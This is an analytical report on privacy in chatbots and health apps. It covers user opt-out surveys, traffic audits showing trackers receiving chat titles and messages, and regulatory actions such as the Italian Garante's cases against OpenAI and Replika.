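In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 15 of them (7%) had opted out of training, while 66 (31%) had deleted their chat history. The 7% figure is the best-known evidence against the argument, often made by companies and regulators, that disclosure gives users control.

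Lack of knowledge explains much of this, since only 61 participants knew that they could opt out. The paper reports that 41 of them, or three-quarters, hadn't done so, but 41 is about two-thirds of 61. The correct number is probably 46, which is three-quarters of 61 and is how many would remain if all 15 participants who opted out were among those who knew. If so, about one in four of those who knew about the setting had used it. Better disclosure might therefore raise the 7% opt-out rate considerably, but not close to a majority. One in four is probably too high an estimate for people in general, because those who care most about privacy are the most likely to have found the setting.

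Many participants also misunderstood what the setting does. When shown a mock-up of it, 114 correctly answered that opting out keeps future chats out of training but doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Another 76 (36%) thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and 21 thought it would do nothing. The first mistake is more harmful because people who believe they can undo past training have little reason to opt out promptly.

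Surveys disagree about how many people know that companies may train models on their chats. In Malki and colleagues' sample, 160 of 211 had heard of this. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, based on a 2024 survey of 3,270 UK adults, reports that most did not know about the training or the option to refuse it. Malki and colleagues' figure is more likely than the UK survey's to be too high, because they defined model training at the start of their questionnaire and over 70% of their participants had a university degree.

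Some people may know that their conversations are used for training and not mind. Of the 211 people, 156 (74%) were at most slightly concerned about training, and it worried the group least of the ten scenarios in the study. People may be less accepting when the information is about health. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults in which fewer than 29% accepted the use of health-related information for training.

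Whether the majority is right to be calm depends on how much of its training data a model can reproduce. Researchers at Stanford and Yale reported in 2026 that they had extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5, so models can store long passages. But the researchers already knew how the book began and could prompt the model to continue. An outsider looking for a stranger's chat doesn't know how it begins, and a chat is unlikely to appear in the training data as often as a famous novel. Google reported finding no personal information in the text that its Gemini 2 models reproduced from memory, though its tests could have missed some. Christakis found few documented cases of a mainstream chatbot revealing someone's private chat from its training data. For an ordinary user, a reviewer reading the chat or a data breach is probably the more immediate risk. The exception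 is someone who enters distinctive work, such as an unpublished theory with a new name, which a later model could reproduce.

A chatbot's answer about whether conversations are used for training is generated text, so it can't replace the company's documents as evidence of what the company does. When Christakis asked all five chatbots this question about unpublished ideas, each first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out, disguising details or using a model that runs on one's own computer.

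King and colleagues conclude that companies should train only on the chats of people who agree. The 7% survey result supports their view that disclosure alone has not put most users in a position to choose, but it doesn't show how many would agree if asked. The survey was small and used paid volunteers, and chance alone means the true rate among similar users could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. Even at 12%, nearly nine in ten would keep the company's default. The default therefore belongs on its own line of the audit record, above the opt-out.

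## Comparing the policy with what the app sends

Even a detailed policy may leave out a company that receives the user's data. To find these omissions, researchers look for other companies' code inside an app and record where the app connects while someone uses it. They then search the policy for each company they found.

### How the comparison works

For a phone app, the work has four steps:

1. List the trackers built into the app. The installation file contains the code that outside companies supplied, and free programs can match it against published lists of known trackers.
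2. Install the app on a test phone, use its main features, and record the internet addresses it contacts. Testers often type an odd, made-up phrase into a chat so that they can search the recorded traffic for it.
3. Work out which company owns each address. For example, doubleclick.net belongs to Google.
4. Search all the service's privacy documents for each company, including the cookie tables. Record whether they name the company, cover it with a category such as "analytics providers", or do neither.

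A chatbot website has no installation file, but the developer tools in a desktop browser list every connection a page makes. An auditor can therefore check a website in a few minutes without special software.

Most studies can identify the companies an app contacts, such as Facebook, but fewer can show what data those companies receive. Apps encrypt their traffic, and many accept only one particular security certificate, which stops testers from decrypting it. Testers can still see the addresses the traffic goes to.

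A recording of an app's traffic also shows data only as far as the first computer the phone reaches. Georgiou and colleagues typed the phrase "PURPLE-CANARY-1234" into 12 mental health apps. In the five whose traffic they could read, the phrase went to the app's own servers. A company can pass a message from its servers to an AI provider or an advertiser without leaving any sign on the phone.

Some websites also send analytics data to their own addresses. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) saw ChatGPT's website send data to a chatgpt.com address in a format associated with two outside analytics firms, Datadog and Statsig. They counted this as ChatGPT's own traffic because of the address, but a recording of the traffic can't show whether OpenAI passes any of the data on.

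Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up by outside developers, are a partial exception because researchers can list the data fields these GPTs send to other services. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 44,102 such fields in 5,286 GPTs. Jazlan and colleagues, summarizing this and a similar audit, report that the link between the data sent and the disclosures was broken in over 37% of GPTs.

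For most services, a traffic recording can show that a policy omits a recipient, but it can't show that the policy is complete.

### Health apps before chatbots

Huckvale and colleagues' 2015 study of British accredited apps, which checked policies for retention periods and user rights, also recorded the apps' network traffic. Of the 79 apps, 70 sent information to online services, and 21 of those had no privacy policy. For 38 of the other 49 (78%), the policy didn't describe the kind of personal information the app sent. But no app sent information that its policy had promised not to send.

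Four years later, Huckvale, Torous and Larsen tested 36 apps for depression and quitting smoking and found that 29 sent data to Google or Facebook for advertising or analytics. Twelve of the 28 apps that sent data to Google disclosed it, as did six of the 12 that sent data to Facebook.

Also in 2019, Quinn Grundy and colleagues published a study in the *BMJ* of the traffic from 24 Android apps about medicines. They recorded each app's normal traffic, then changed details about an invented user one at a time and watched for changes in what the app sent. This method can reveal that an app is sending a detail even when the detail is in an unfamiliar format.

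The researchers found that 19 of the 24 apps shared user data, and that 55 organizations, including the developers themselves, received or processed it. They also counted 216 further companies that could receive the data, based on the recipients' own accounts of whom they could share it with. Later papers often repeat this figure as if the data had reached those companies, but the researchers did not observe that.

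### Twenty-five mental health apps

Georgiou and colleagues compared apps with their policies in the most detail. In July 2026 they collected the installation files and policies of 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching. They used a program called MobSF to search the files for 432 known trackers, and a second program to list the permissions each app declares, which are the phone functions it may ask to use, such as the camera.

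They then recorded the traffic from 20 of the apps on a Samsung phone while signing in, chatting or writing journal entries. They left out the other five, which need an access code from an employer or health provider. The researchers could decrypt the traffic of eight apps. For the other 12, they saw only the addresses the traffic went to.

| What they compared | Number found | Result |
|---|---|---|
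| Trackers built into the apps | 127, from 36 different trackers | Policies name 19 (15%) |
| Apps with at least one tracker | 25 | In 24, the policy leaves out at least one; 13 apps' policies name none |
| Apps used on the phone | 20 | 19 contacted at least one tracker that their policy doesn't name |
| Camera and microphone permissions | 33, in 21 apps | Policies disclose 20 (61%) |
| Apps with a camera or microphone permission | 21 | In 11, the policy leaves out at least one |

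Limbic was the only app whose policy named all its trackers, and it had just two. Even if the 25 apps had been a random sample, the true share of apps with an unnamed tracker could have been as low as 80%.

The 15% figure counts each piece of code as one tracker, and some companies supply several. For example, MobSF lists Facebook Login and Facebook Share separately, and each appeared in nine apps. Talkie accounts for 21 of the 127 trackers. With each app weighted equally, policies name an average of 20% of their apps' trackers.

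Trackers also differ in how intrusive they are. The researchers recorded 77 cases of an app contacting a tracking service, and 32 of them (42%) involved services for advertising or for measuring which ad led someone to install the app. Most of the rest were for counting use, reporting crashes or sending notifications. Still, 14 of the 20 apps contacted at least one advertising or ad-measurement service.

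An advertising company can learn sensitive information, such as that someone uses a therapy app, without reading any messages. Android gives each phone an advertising ID that is the same in every app, so a company with code in both a therapy app and a shopping app can tell that one person uses both. Nine of the 25 apps contained Facebook's code, and three of those nine had policies that mentioned Facebook, compared with six of 12 in the 2019 study. These samples are too small to show a decline, but there is no sign of improvement.

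The disclosure rates for permissions (61%) and trackers (15%) are based on different standards. A policy counted as disclosing microphone access if it mentioned audio recordings, but it had to name a tracker to count as disclosing it. The tracker rate would have been much higher if a phrase like "analytics services" had been enough.

The researchers also checked other permissions, such as access to the calendar, and found 23 undisclosed permissions in 17 apps, including the 13 for cameras and microphones. Some had a clear use. The journaling app Rosebud, for instance, records voice entries, but its policy doesn't mention audio. Seven apps, including Aura and Yana, declared a camera or microphone permission that they had no obvious need for and that their policies didn't mention.

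Limbic has since replied that its app never uses the microphone and that the permission came with Intercom's customer-support chat code. It said it would remove the permission, which is a better remedy than disclosing microphone use in the policy, since that disclosure would have been wrong. Noah replied that it doesn't use the camera or the activity sensor, and that it had asked its developers to update both the policy and the permissions.

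### Following Talkie through the steps

Talkie lets people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. It has more than 10 million downloads on Google Play and is free with ads.

**The installation file.** MobSF found 21 trackers, the most in the sample. Several belong to advertising networks, including AppLovin, Mintegral and TikTok's Pangle.

While in use, Talkie contacted 13 tracking services. Eight were advertising networks: AdMob, AppLovin, BidMachine, Fyber, InMobi, Mintegral, Pangle and Unity. It also contacted Facebook, two firms that measure how well ads work (Adjust and AppsFlyer), and two Google services, one for analytics and one for crash reports. The test phrase appeared in the traffic to Talkie's own servers.

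The policy names none of the 21 trackers. It discloses the camera and microphone permissions, but not the permissions to read and change the calendar and the phone's stored files.

Calling these "21 undisclosed trackers" would overstate the evidence. Eight of them are in the app but have no recorded contact. The app did connect to the other 13, which gave them at least the phone's internet address, but Georgiou and colleagues reported only which services the app contacted, not what each one received. They don't claim that any advertising network received a chat.

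The recording doesn't show who runs the AI model either. A fair entry would be: "In summer 2026, Talkie for Android contacted 13 tracking services during use, eight of them advertising networks. Its policy names none of them. The content sent to them and the AI provider are unknown."

She should also copy any general sentence about advertising partners into the entry. A user who reads that sentence can tell that advertisers are involved, but not that there are eight networks.

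### Chatbot websites

Three studies in 2026 recorded traffic from general chatbots, and all three found that conversation data reached outside companies.

| Study | Services | Test | Conversation data sent to outside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 websites | One chat with each | Full text from three; the chat's web address or ID number from 15 |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 websites | Several chats with each, returning to earlier ones | Chat titles from 21; the user's exact words from nine |
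| Oliveira and colleagues | Nine websites and eight Android apps | Different cookie choices, plans and privacy settings | Links, titles, messages or screenshots from six websites and three apps |

Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into each of the 20 chatbots, and 17 contacted at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" service that records what appears on a page so the website's owner can watch how people use it.

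All 20 privacy policies disclosed that the company may collect and use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support. Eight described categories of recipients or purposes without naming the outside companies that the researchers had observed. Three chatbots (Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai) contacted no outside companies, so eight of 17 is probably a fairer rate than eight of 20. Gemini used Google Analytics, but the researchers didn't count it as an outside company because Google owns both.

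A partial list of recipients can mislead more than a general phrase, because readers may reasonably think the list is complete. The policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn all name some recipients but leave out Clarity, which received the conversation text. By contrast, the policies of Claude and OpenRouter list many of the companies on their websites and describe the data each type of company receives. But a service can disclose well and still share a good deal. Claude's site, for example, sent the user's name and email address to Intercom as soon as the chat page loaded.

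Seven of the 20 chatbots offered private or temporary chats, which protected users much better than ordinary chats. No outside company received conversation content or the user's identity from them. The notices shown when these chats open describe retention, training and personalization but don't mention tracking, so the companies could withdraw this protection without breaking a promise.

### How a chat title reaches an advertiser

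*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens inside the browser. After the first message, most chatbots generate a short title for the conversation and use it as the title of the web page. Tracking scripts report page titles automatically, without the user choosing to send them. On a shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but on a chatbot it summarizes what the user asked.

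You.com put the user's question in the page's web address, which tracking scripts report, so Google's advertising service received the whole question.

The researchers tested 25 general chatbots and 17 for education, health or law between 6 and 20 May 2026. They created accounts, asked everyday and sensitive questions, and moved between chats. For nine of the general chatbots that had shared chat titles, they also tested which action sent the data. Six sent the title or the question when the user submitted a message. The other three (QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn) did so only when the user went back to an earlier chat. A single-message test like the one by Jazlan and colleagues would miss the data these three send, so an auditor should open an old conversation before ending the recording.

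The study lists iAsk twice, as an education tool and as a mental health companion. The total of 42 includes it once, but the counts of 21 services that sent titles and nine that sent users' exact words include it twice. The corrected counts are 20 and eight. Two of the 20, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, sent only the name of the character the user was talking to, though some characters' names could be revealing.

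Bekos and colleagues' count of eight services that sent users' exact words is probably too low. It leaves out SeaArt, ChatOn and Genspark, although Jazlan and colleagues had seen all three do so a few weeks earlier. The services may have changed, but the search methods also differed. Jazlan and colleagues unpacked compressed data before searching it, while Bekos and colleagues describe searching only for the original text and the form it takes in web addresses.

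Eleven of the 13 general chatbots that sent conversation data also sent the user's email address to a tracking company, sometimes as a hashed string. Eight of them sent both the address and conversation data to the same company. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation title and the email address together in one request to Meta and in another to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

Of the seven health chatbots tested, only iAsk's companion mode sent conversation data to a tracker. It sent Google the words the researchers typed about anxiety and, in a separate request, the email address in readable form.

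Bekos and colleagues also read the policies of the services that sent conversation data. Many disclose analytics and advertising tools and describe the data collected as page views, clicks and time spent. On their reading, none acknowledges that a page view on a chatbot can include the subject of the chat. The omission is easy to miss because the policy discloses the tracking, may name the tracking company, and describes the data in words that would be accurate for an ordinary website. Several policies also state that the company doesn't sell or share data for targeted advertising, although advertising trackers were collecting chat titles on the same sites. The paper doesn't give the number of these policies, so a rate can't be calculated from it.

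### Nine services and the choice of cookies

Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, tested what happens when users change their settings. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues found 44 outside organizations across nine AI services, and at least one advertising or tracking service in each. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, lists the nine as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI.

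Some trackers became active only after the user accepted non-essential cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize a browser. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active even when the user rejected these cookies, though some of those services may do ordinary jobs such as error reporting. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so their counts apply to users who do the same. An auditor should record the traffic once after accepting cookies and once after rejecting them.

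The same team had published early results on four of the services in May. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Guillermo Suárez-Tangil, as saying that the policies disclose advertising trackers and "business partners" but never clearly state that the companies share conversations.

The team's most alarming finding was that trackers could have read whole conversations on some services. Each chat has its own web address, and on those services anyone with the address, including a tracker that received it, could open the chat without logging in. The blogger ndurner objects in *LeakyLM* that the May report overstated this risk. Of the four services, only Grok and some Perplexity settings had links that could give a tracker access, and the researchers had no evidence that any tracker had read a chat.

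That objection is fair for links. A tracker learns little more from a link that opens only for its owner than that the same person returned to the same chat. The objection doesn't apply to titles, which reveal the subject without anyone opening the chat. An auditor should therefore list links, titles and message text separately, and test whether each link opens in a logged-out browser.

### What a gap can mean

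A company may appear in an app or its traffic but not in the policy for innocent reasons. Its code may never run, the policy may cover it by category without naming it, or the developer may have copied a standard policy and never compared it with the app.

Unused code explains some of the gap in the mental health apps, but not most of it. The 20 apps that Georgiou and colleagues used contained 111 trackers, and the researchers saw the apps contact 77 services. The 20 policies together name only 17 trackers, so even if the other 34 trackers never ran, at least 60 of the 77 contacts (78%) were with services that the app's policy didn't name. Fewer than 34 trackers were probably unused, because a few days of testing won't trigger everything an app can do.

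Both the GDPR and California's rules allow policies to give categories instead of names, so an unnamed tracker is not in itself a violation. Georgiou and colleagues found that seven of the 20 apps contained three or more trackers but used only generic language in their policies. The 15% figure is therefore a sound measure of how often policies name trackers, but not of the share of trackers that companies disclose lawfully.

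Carelessness probably explains a good part of the rest. Georgiou and colleagues found no evidence of malicious intent, and several companies acted once someone told them. For example, TheLawGPT, another legal assistant, changed its tracker's settings after Bekos and colleagues wrote to it. But the information was available to developers. Google's terms require them to disclose their use of Google Analytics. Facebook, whose code was in nine of the apps, and AppsFlyer, whose code was in ten, have similar rules and publish what their code collects.

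An auditor can't tell whether an omission was deliberate and doesn't need to, since the user learns equally little either way. She can word her findings to match the evidence.

| What the auditor finds | What she can write |
|---|---|
| Tracker code in the app, no recorded contact | "Contains code from X; contact not observed" |
| Contact with X; the policy has a category that fits | "Contacts X; policy covers it as 'analytics providers' but doesn't name it" |
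| Contact with X; nothing in the policy fits | "Contacts X; not disclosed" |
| Message text or a chat title in data sent to X; the policy mentions only page views | "Sends chat titles to X; policy doesn't disclose that conversation data is included" |
| Advertising data sent to X; the policy denies sharing data with advertisers | "Contradicts the policy", with both pieces of evidence |

The last row needs the most care, because a denial may use "sell" or "share" in a narrow legal sense. She should quote the sentence in full and save the recording.

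Each entry also needs the app's version, the place, the cookie choice and the date. While Bekos and colleagues were still working on their study, ChatGPT and Grok both removed the trackers that had been collecting chat titles. An accurate entry on either service from early May 2026 would have been out of date by the time the paper came out.

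## What regulators and app stores do about missing disclosures

Reporting a finding such as "Contacts X; not disclosed" to the company is usually the quickest way to get it acted on. Hapday published a new policy three days after researchers wrote to it, and TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings. Auditors should save their evidence before contacting the company, because a corrected policy replaces the page they want to cite.

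### Where to take a complaint

| Where | Who can complain | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Anyone | Correct the policy, the settings or the app | May ignore a complaint that isn't a formal request under a privacy law |
| An EU data protection authority | Someone whose data the company handles; others can send a tip | Order changes, restrict or ban the use of data, and fine up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Often has to pass the case to the country where the company has its EU base |
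| The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | Sue or settle over deceptive or unfair practices, and bar a company from repeating them | Doesn't resolve individual complaints; usually can't fine a company for a first false promise |
| A state attorney general, or in California also the CPPA | Usually residents of the state | Seek penalties and changes in practice | Depends on the state's law |
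| An app store | Anyone with access to the store | Reject an update or remove the app | Covers only apps, and rarely explains its decisions |

An auditor in the EU who opens a test account can file a GDPR complaint herself, because the company handles her data. The data protection authority then has three months to tell her about its progress or decision.

The best point to emphasize in a complaint depends on which regulator receives it. In Europe, omitting an item that Article 13 of the GDPR requires is itself a violation. The FTC typically brings privacy cases against companies that broke a promise, so it will probably be more interested in a policy that contradicts the app's network traffic than in one that omits the subject.

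Apple requires an app's privacy policy to list the data collected and all their uses, and to explain how long the company keeps data and how users can have them deleted. Google Play requires developers to disclose whom they share personal data with, and how they retain and delete them. But Google doesn't seem to check policies against apps closely. Georgiou and colleagues studied 25 mental health apps in its store, and 24 had policies that left out at least one tracker. Enforcing a specific rule can change what apps disclose. Apple's rule on outside AI, for example, led Ash's maker to name its providers at sign-up.

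### OpenAI and the Italian regulator

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, has brought some of the most detailed cases about what chatbot companies leave out of their privacy policies. Its case against OpenAI began in March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. On 30 March the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there.

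The Garante examined the policy in force that day, which OpenAI had last updated on 14 March. Its decision, the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), lists four faults. OpenAI had published the policy only in English, and had not put the link where people could read it before entering their sign-up details. The policy covered only users, although OpenAI had also trained its models on web pages that mentioned people who had never used ChatGPT. It also didn't explain that OpenAI trained its models on users' own data.

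OpenAI's policy referred to providing and improving its services, but the Garante considered this too generic to tell users about training. An auditor who records "improve our services" as unclear applies much the same standard.

In April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met a list of nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had:

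- published an explanation of how it trains its models;
- put links to the policy on its home, login and sign-up pages;
- added a form for refusing training, and another for Europeans who wanted to object or have data deleted;
- chosen "legitimate interest" as its legal ground for training.

OpenAI later confirmed that people without an account had no way to refuse until the Garante intervened.

The Garante still fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The fine also covered OpenAI's failure to report the bug to the Garante, its lack of a legal ground for training, its lack of age checks, and a publicity campaign it launched without the Garante's agreement. The €15 million was therefore not a penalty for an incomplete privacy policy alone.

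OpenAI appealed the Garante's decision to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court in Rome. The court suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s* (2026) that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no power to decide the case.

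Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by February, but the court held that the Garante should have passed the whole case to Ireland.

The court never considered whether the policy was adequate, so Cross-Border Data Forum's statement that the ruling overturned the "substance" of the decision is misleading. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to consider the policy's adequacy. Garante Privacy has removed the decision from its website, a step it describes as temporary, so anyone who cites it needs a copy from elsewhere and should mention the annulment. Papers written before the ruling, such as the one by Tao and colleagues, present the fine as settled.

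### Replika and Character.AI

The Garante's case against Luka, the San Francisco company that makes the companion app Replika, is more useful to an auditor because the Garante examined the privacy policy almost line by line in its decision, the *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). It compared the version in force when it blocked the app in February 2023 with the one Luka published a year later.

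| Fault in the 2022 policy | The 2024 policy |
|---|---|
| No legal ground for each use of data | Corrected |
| No statement that the service was only for adults | Corrected |
| Wording that implied automated decisions about users | Removed |
| No retention period, or criteria for setting one | Still missing |
| Misleading wording about sending data to the United States | Could still mislead |
| Available only in English | Still only in English |

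The 2022 policy also didn't distinguish between using chats to run the chatbot and using them to develop the model. The Garante didn't list this among the faults that remained.

In March 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had procedures for keeping and deleting data, but two years later its policy still gave no retention period or criteria. This omission seems easy to correct. Good internal procedures evidently don't excuse a company from describing them. The Garante gave Luka thirty days to correct the remaining faults.

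In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the company behind Replika, partly for the app's lack of age checks. It also opened a new investigation into how Luka trains its model. According to the announcement, an appeal is pending. The argument that succeeded for OpenAI may not help Luka, because Luka had not shown the Garante that it had any base in the EU.

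In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly for shortcomings in its privacy notice, the news agency Radiocor reported. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026) lists Articles 13 and 14 among the provisions the company violated. The largest of the three fines is almost a hundred times the smallest, and each covers other violations too, so a company can't use them to estimate the likely cost of a missing disclosure.

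### Official checks and American cases

Some regulators also review many companies at once. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, chose the duty to inform people about how their data is used as the subject of its coordinated action for 2026. Participating authorities ask companies in their own countries similar questions and can open investigations. Earlier rounds on other subjects ended with a joint report.

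South Korea's privacy commission has scored large companies' privacy policies since 2024 on whether the content is adequate, easy to read and easy to find. Its 2025 round included generative AI services and health apps. Annual official scores could show change better than separate academic studies if the commission keeps its criteria and its choice of companies stable. Companies may also start writing their policies to suit the scoring, much as Chinese app developers seem to have copied the model policy in their national standard.

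In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the duty to inform. A company that doesn't handle much data could skip the notice if it has a clear, limited relationship with the person and good reason to believe they already know who is using their data and why. A plumber with a list of clients might qualify. A company that passes data to others would not, which rules out almost every chatbot and health app in the studies of trackers.

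US regulators have concentrated on broken privacy promises. In 2023 the FTC required the online therapy service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million because it had promised to keep health information private and then shared data with Facebook and other companies for advertising. In July 2025 California's attorney general reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline. He alleged, among other things, that it had given advertisers the titles of articles people read, which could suggest a diagnosis. Several AI services have sent trackers the titles of chats, which can be at least as revealing.

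The FTC has also begun to look at companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's maker, to answer questions about how they use and share what people type to these chatbots, and what they tell users about it. Such an order gathers information and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

### What makes companies change their policies

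Tao and colleagues compared the dates of AI companies' policy changes with 18 events, some product launches and others actions by regulators. Changes connected with a launch tended to appear at about the same time as the product. Those connected with a regulator's action came later and affected only the company involved. OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds and model training about a month after the Italian order. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court in August 2024 over X's use of Europeans' data to train Grok.

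General measures had less visible effect. US companies changed their policies little around the time of the 2023 presidential order on AI, which was aimed mostly at federal agencies. Only Mistral mentioned the EU's AI Act, in a supplement.

Tao and colleagues present these matches as correlations, and some are weak. Their archive has nine versions of xAI's policy over about 20 months, or one every two and a half months on average. A new version would often appear within three months of any date, whether or not a regulator had acted. The content of xAI's additions fits the Irish case better than their timing does. The evidence for OpenAI is much stronger because the Garante's file contains both the order and OpenAI's letter listing what it had changed in response.

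A general law can also change privacy policies if it specifies what they must contain, as the GDPR does. In a 2019 study, Martin Degeling and colleagues followed 6,579 popular websites in the EU as the law took effect in May 2018. By then, 84.5% had a privacy policy, and 72.6% of the sites that already had one updated it around that date. So many updates at once are hard to explain without the law.

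Thomas Linden and colleagues compared more than 6,000 policies from before and after the GDPR. The policies became longer and covered more of the required topics, but sometimes in less specific terms. Websites outside the EU also rewrote theirs, so they can't serve as a control group. Another study, cited by Tao and colleagues, found that the share of vague statements in website policies grew over time.

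These results fit what later audits of AI companies found. Most companies now mention data retention, which the GDPR covers explicitly, but few give a period that users could apply to their own chats. Regulators that want precise statements probably have to require them, since many companies will write general ones if the rules allow it.

### Whether Chinese health apps improved

Ni and colleagues (2021) found that the privacy policies of Chinese chronic disease apps scored an average of 40.4 out of 100. Lin and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of mental health apps using the same 61 items and found an average of 60.8. The difference is about 12 items per policy on average, too many for a few borderline judgements to explain.

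These two samples aren't enough to establish a trend. The first had 33 policies and the second 115, from different kinds of app, and nobody scored the same apps twice. The raters within each pair agreed closely, but one pair may have been stricter than the other, and the results on deletion by third parties suggest that the two pairs interpreted at least one item differently.

The averages also leave out apps whose policies the researchers couldn't read. If the 31 apps that Lin and colleagues excluded for this reason had scored zero, the 2025 average would have been about 48.

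Chinese policies probably did improve, since the rise is large and appears under every heading, and since policies for mental health apps in 2020 also disclosed users' rights less often. But 20 points is not a reliable measure of the improvement, and the studies can't show how much of it came from the 2021 privacy law. Since 2019, Chinese regulators had also been publishing lists of apps that broke privacy rules, which gave developers another reason to revise their policies. Having the 2025 raters score the original 33 policies would take fairly little work and would settle whether the two groups of raters were equally strict.

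### Whether fuller disclosure helps users

Better policies may still do little for the people they are written for. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that disclosure rules for AI often fail. They discuss laws that make developers describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013, but much of the argument applies to privacy policies as well. They identify three gaps:

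- **Specification.** A law may not require the information that would serve its purpose. AB 2013 makes developers disclose whether their training data include personal information, but a user who wants to know whether her own chats are included learns very little from a "yes".
- **Enforcement.** Outsiders often can't check whether a disclosure is true. A model can learn from a document without ever reproducing it, so a failure to extract a chat doesn't prove that the company never trained on it.
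- **Impact.** Even an accurate disclosure may not change what companies do or what the public understands.

There is some evidence for the impact gap among chatbot users. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 people in the United States between August and October 2025. The recruitment notice didn't mention privacy, so that participants would be less inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Fourteen participants chose tools mainly for their popularity, and ten of those 14 took popularity as a sign of better security and privacy. Information about privacy rarely affected the choice, partly because participants found it incomplete or didn't believe it.

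The sample is small, and people can't always say accurately why they chose something, but the result fits the survey by Malki and colleagues, in which 7% had opted out of training. Privacy mattered more after people had started using a tool. Uncertainty about privacy made participants less willing to use AI for serious matters and contributed to some giving up a tool.

Given this evidence, it would be unwise to rely on policies to guide individual users, but the case for disclosure is stronger when regulators use policies as evidence. Luka told the Garante that it had staff in the Netherlands, which would have moved the Replika case to the Dutch regulator. The Garante checked successive versions of the policy and the terms of service, found no mention of a Dutch office, and rejected the claim, which Luka had not backed with documents. It also concluded that the policy was misleading after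 comparing its clause on consent to transfers to the United States with Luka's letter, which argued that no such transfer took place.

The Texas attorney general used companies' documents in a similar way in August 2025, when he began investigating Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that people might mistake for mental health services. He contrasted the chatbots' assurances of confidentiality with terms of service that allow the companies to log conversations and use them for advertising and development.

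Researchers also depend on privacy policies because they can record an app's traffic to see where data went, but only the policy shows what the company had told users.

Relying on policies as evidence lets a company reduce its legal risk by promising less. Companies have this incentive in the United States, where the most common privacy case starts from a broken promise. The incentive is weaker where the law names the item that a company must disclose. Luka made no promise about retention that it could break, but the Garante charged it for the omission. Connecticut's requirement for a statement on model training should work the same way, since a company that leaves the statement out breaks the law even if the rest of its policy is true.

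Shen and colleagues also support keeping disclosure, which they call a necessary first step for protecting personal information. They want laws to match what companies disclose to the purpose and to provide ways of checking it. People interviewed by Cao and colleagues similarly wanted independent evaluations of AI tools. An evaluator can do much more with a policy that names recipients and retention periods than with one that mentions "partners" and "as long as necessary".
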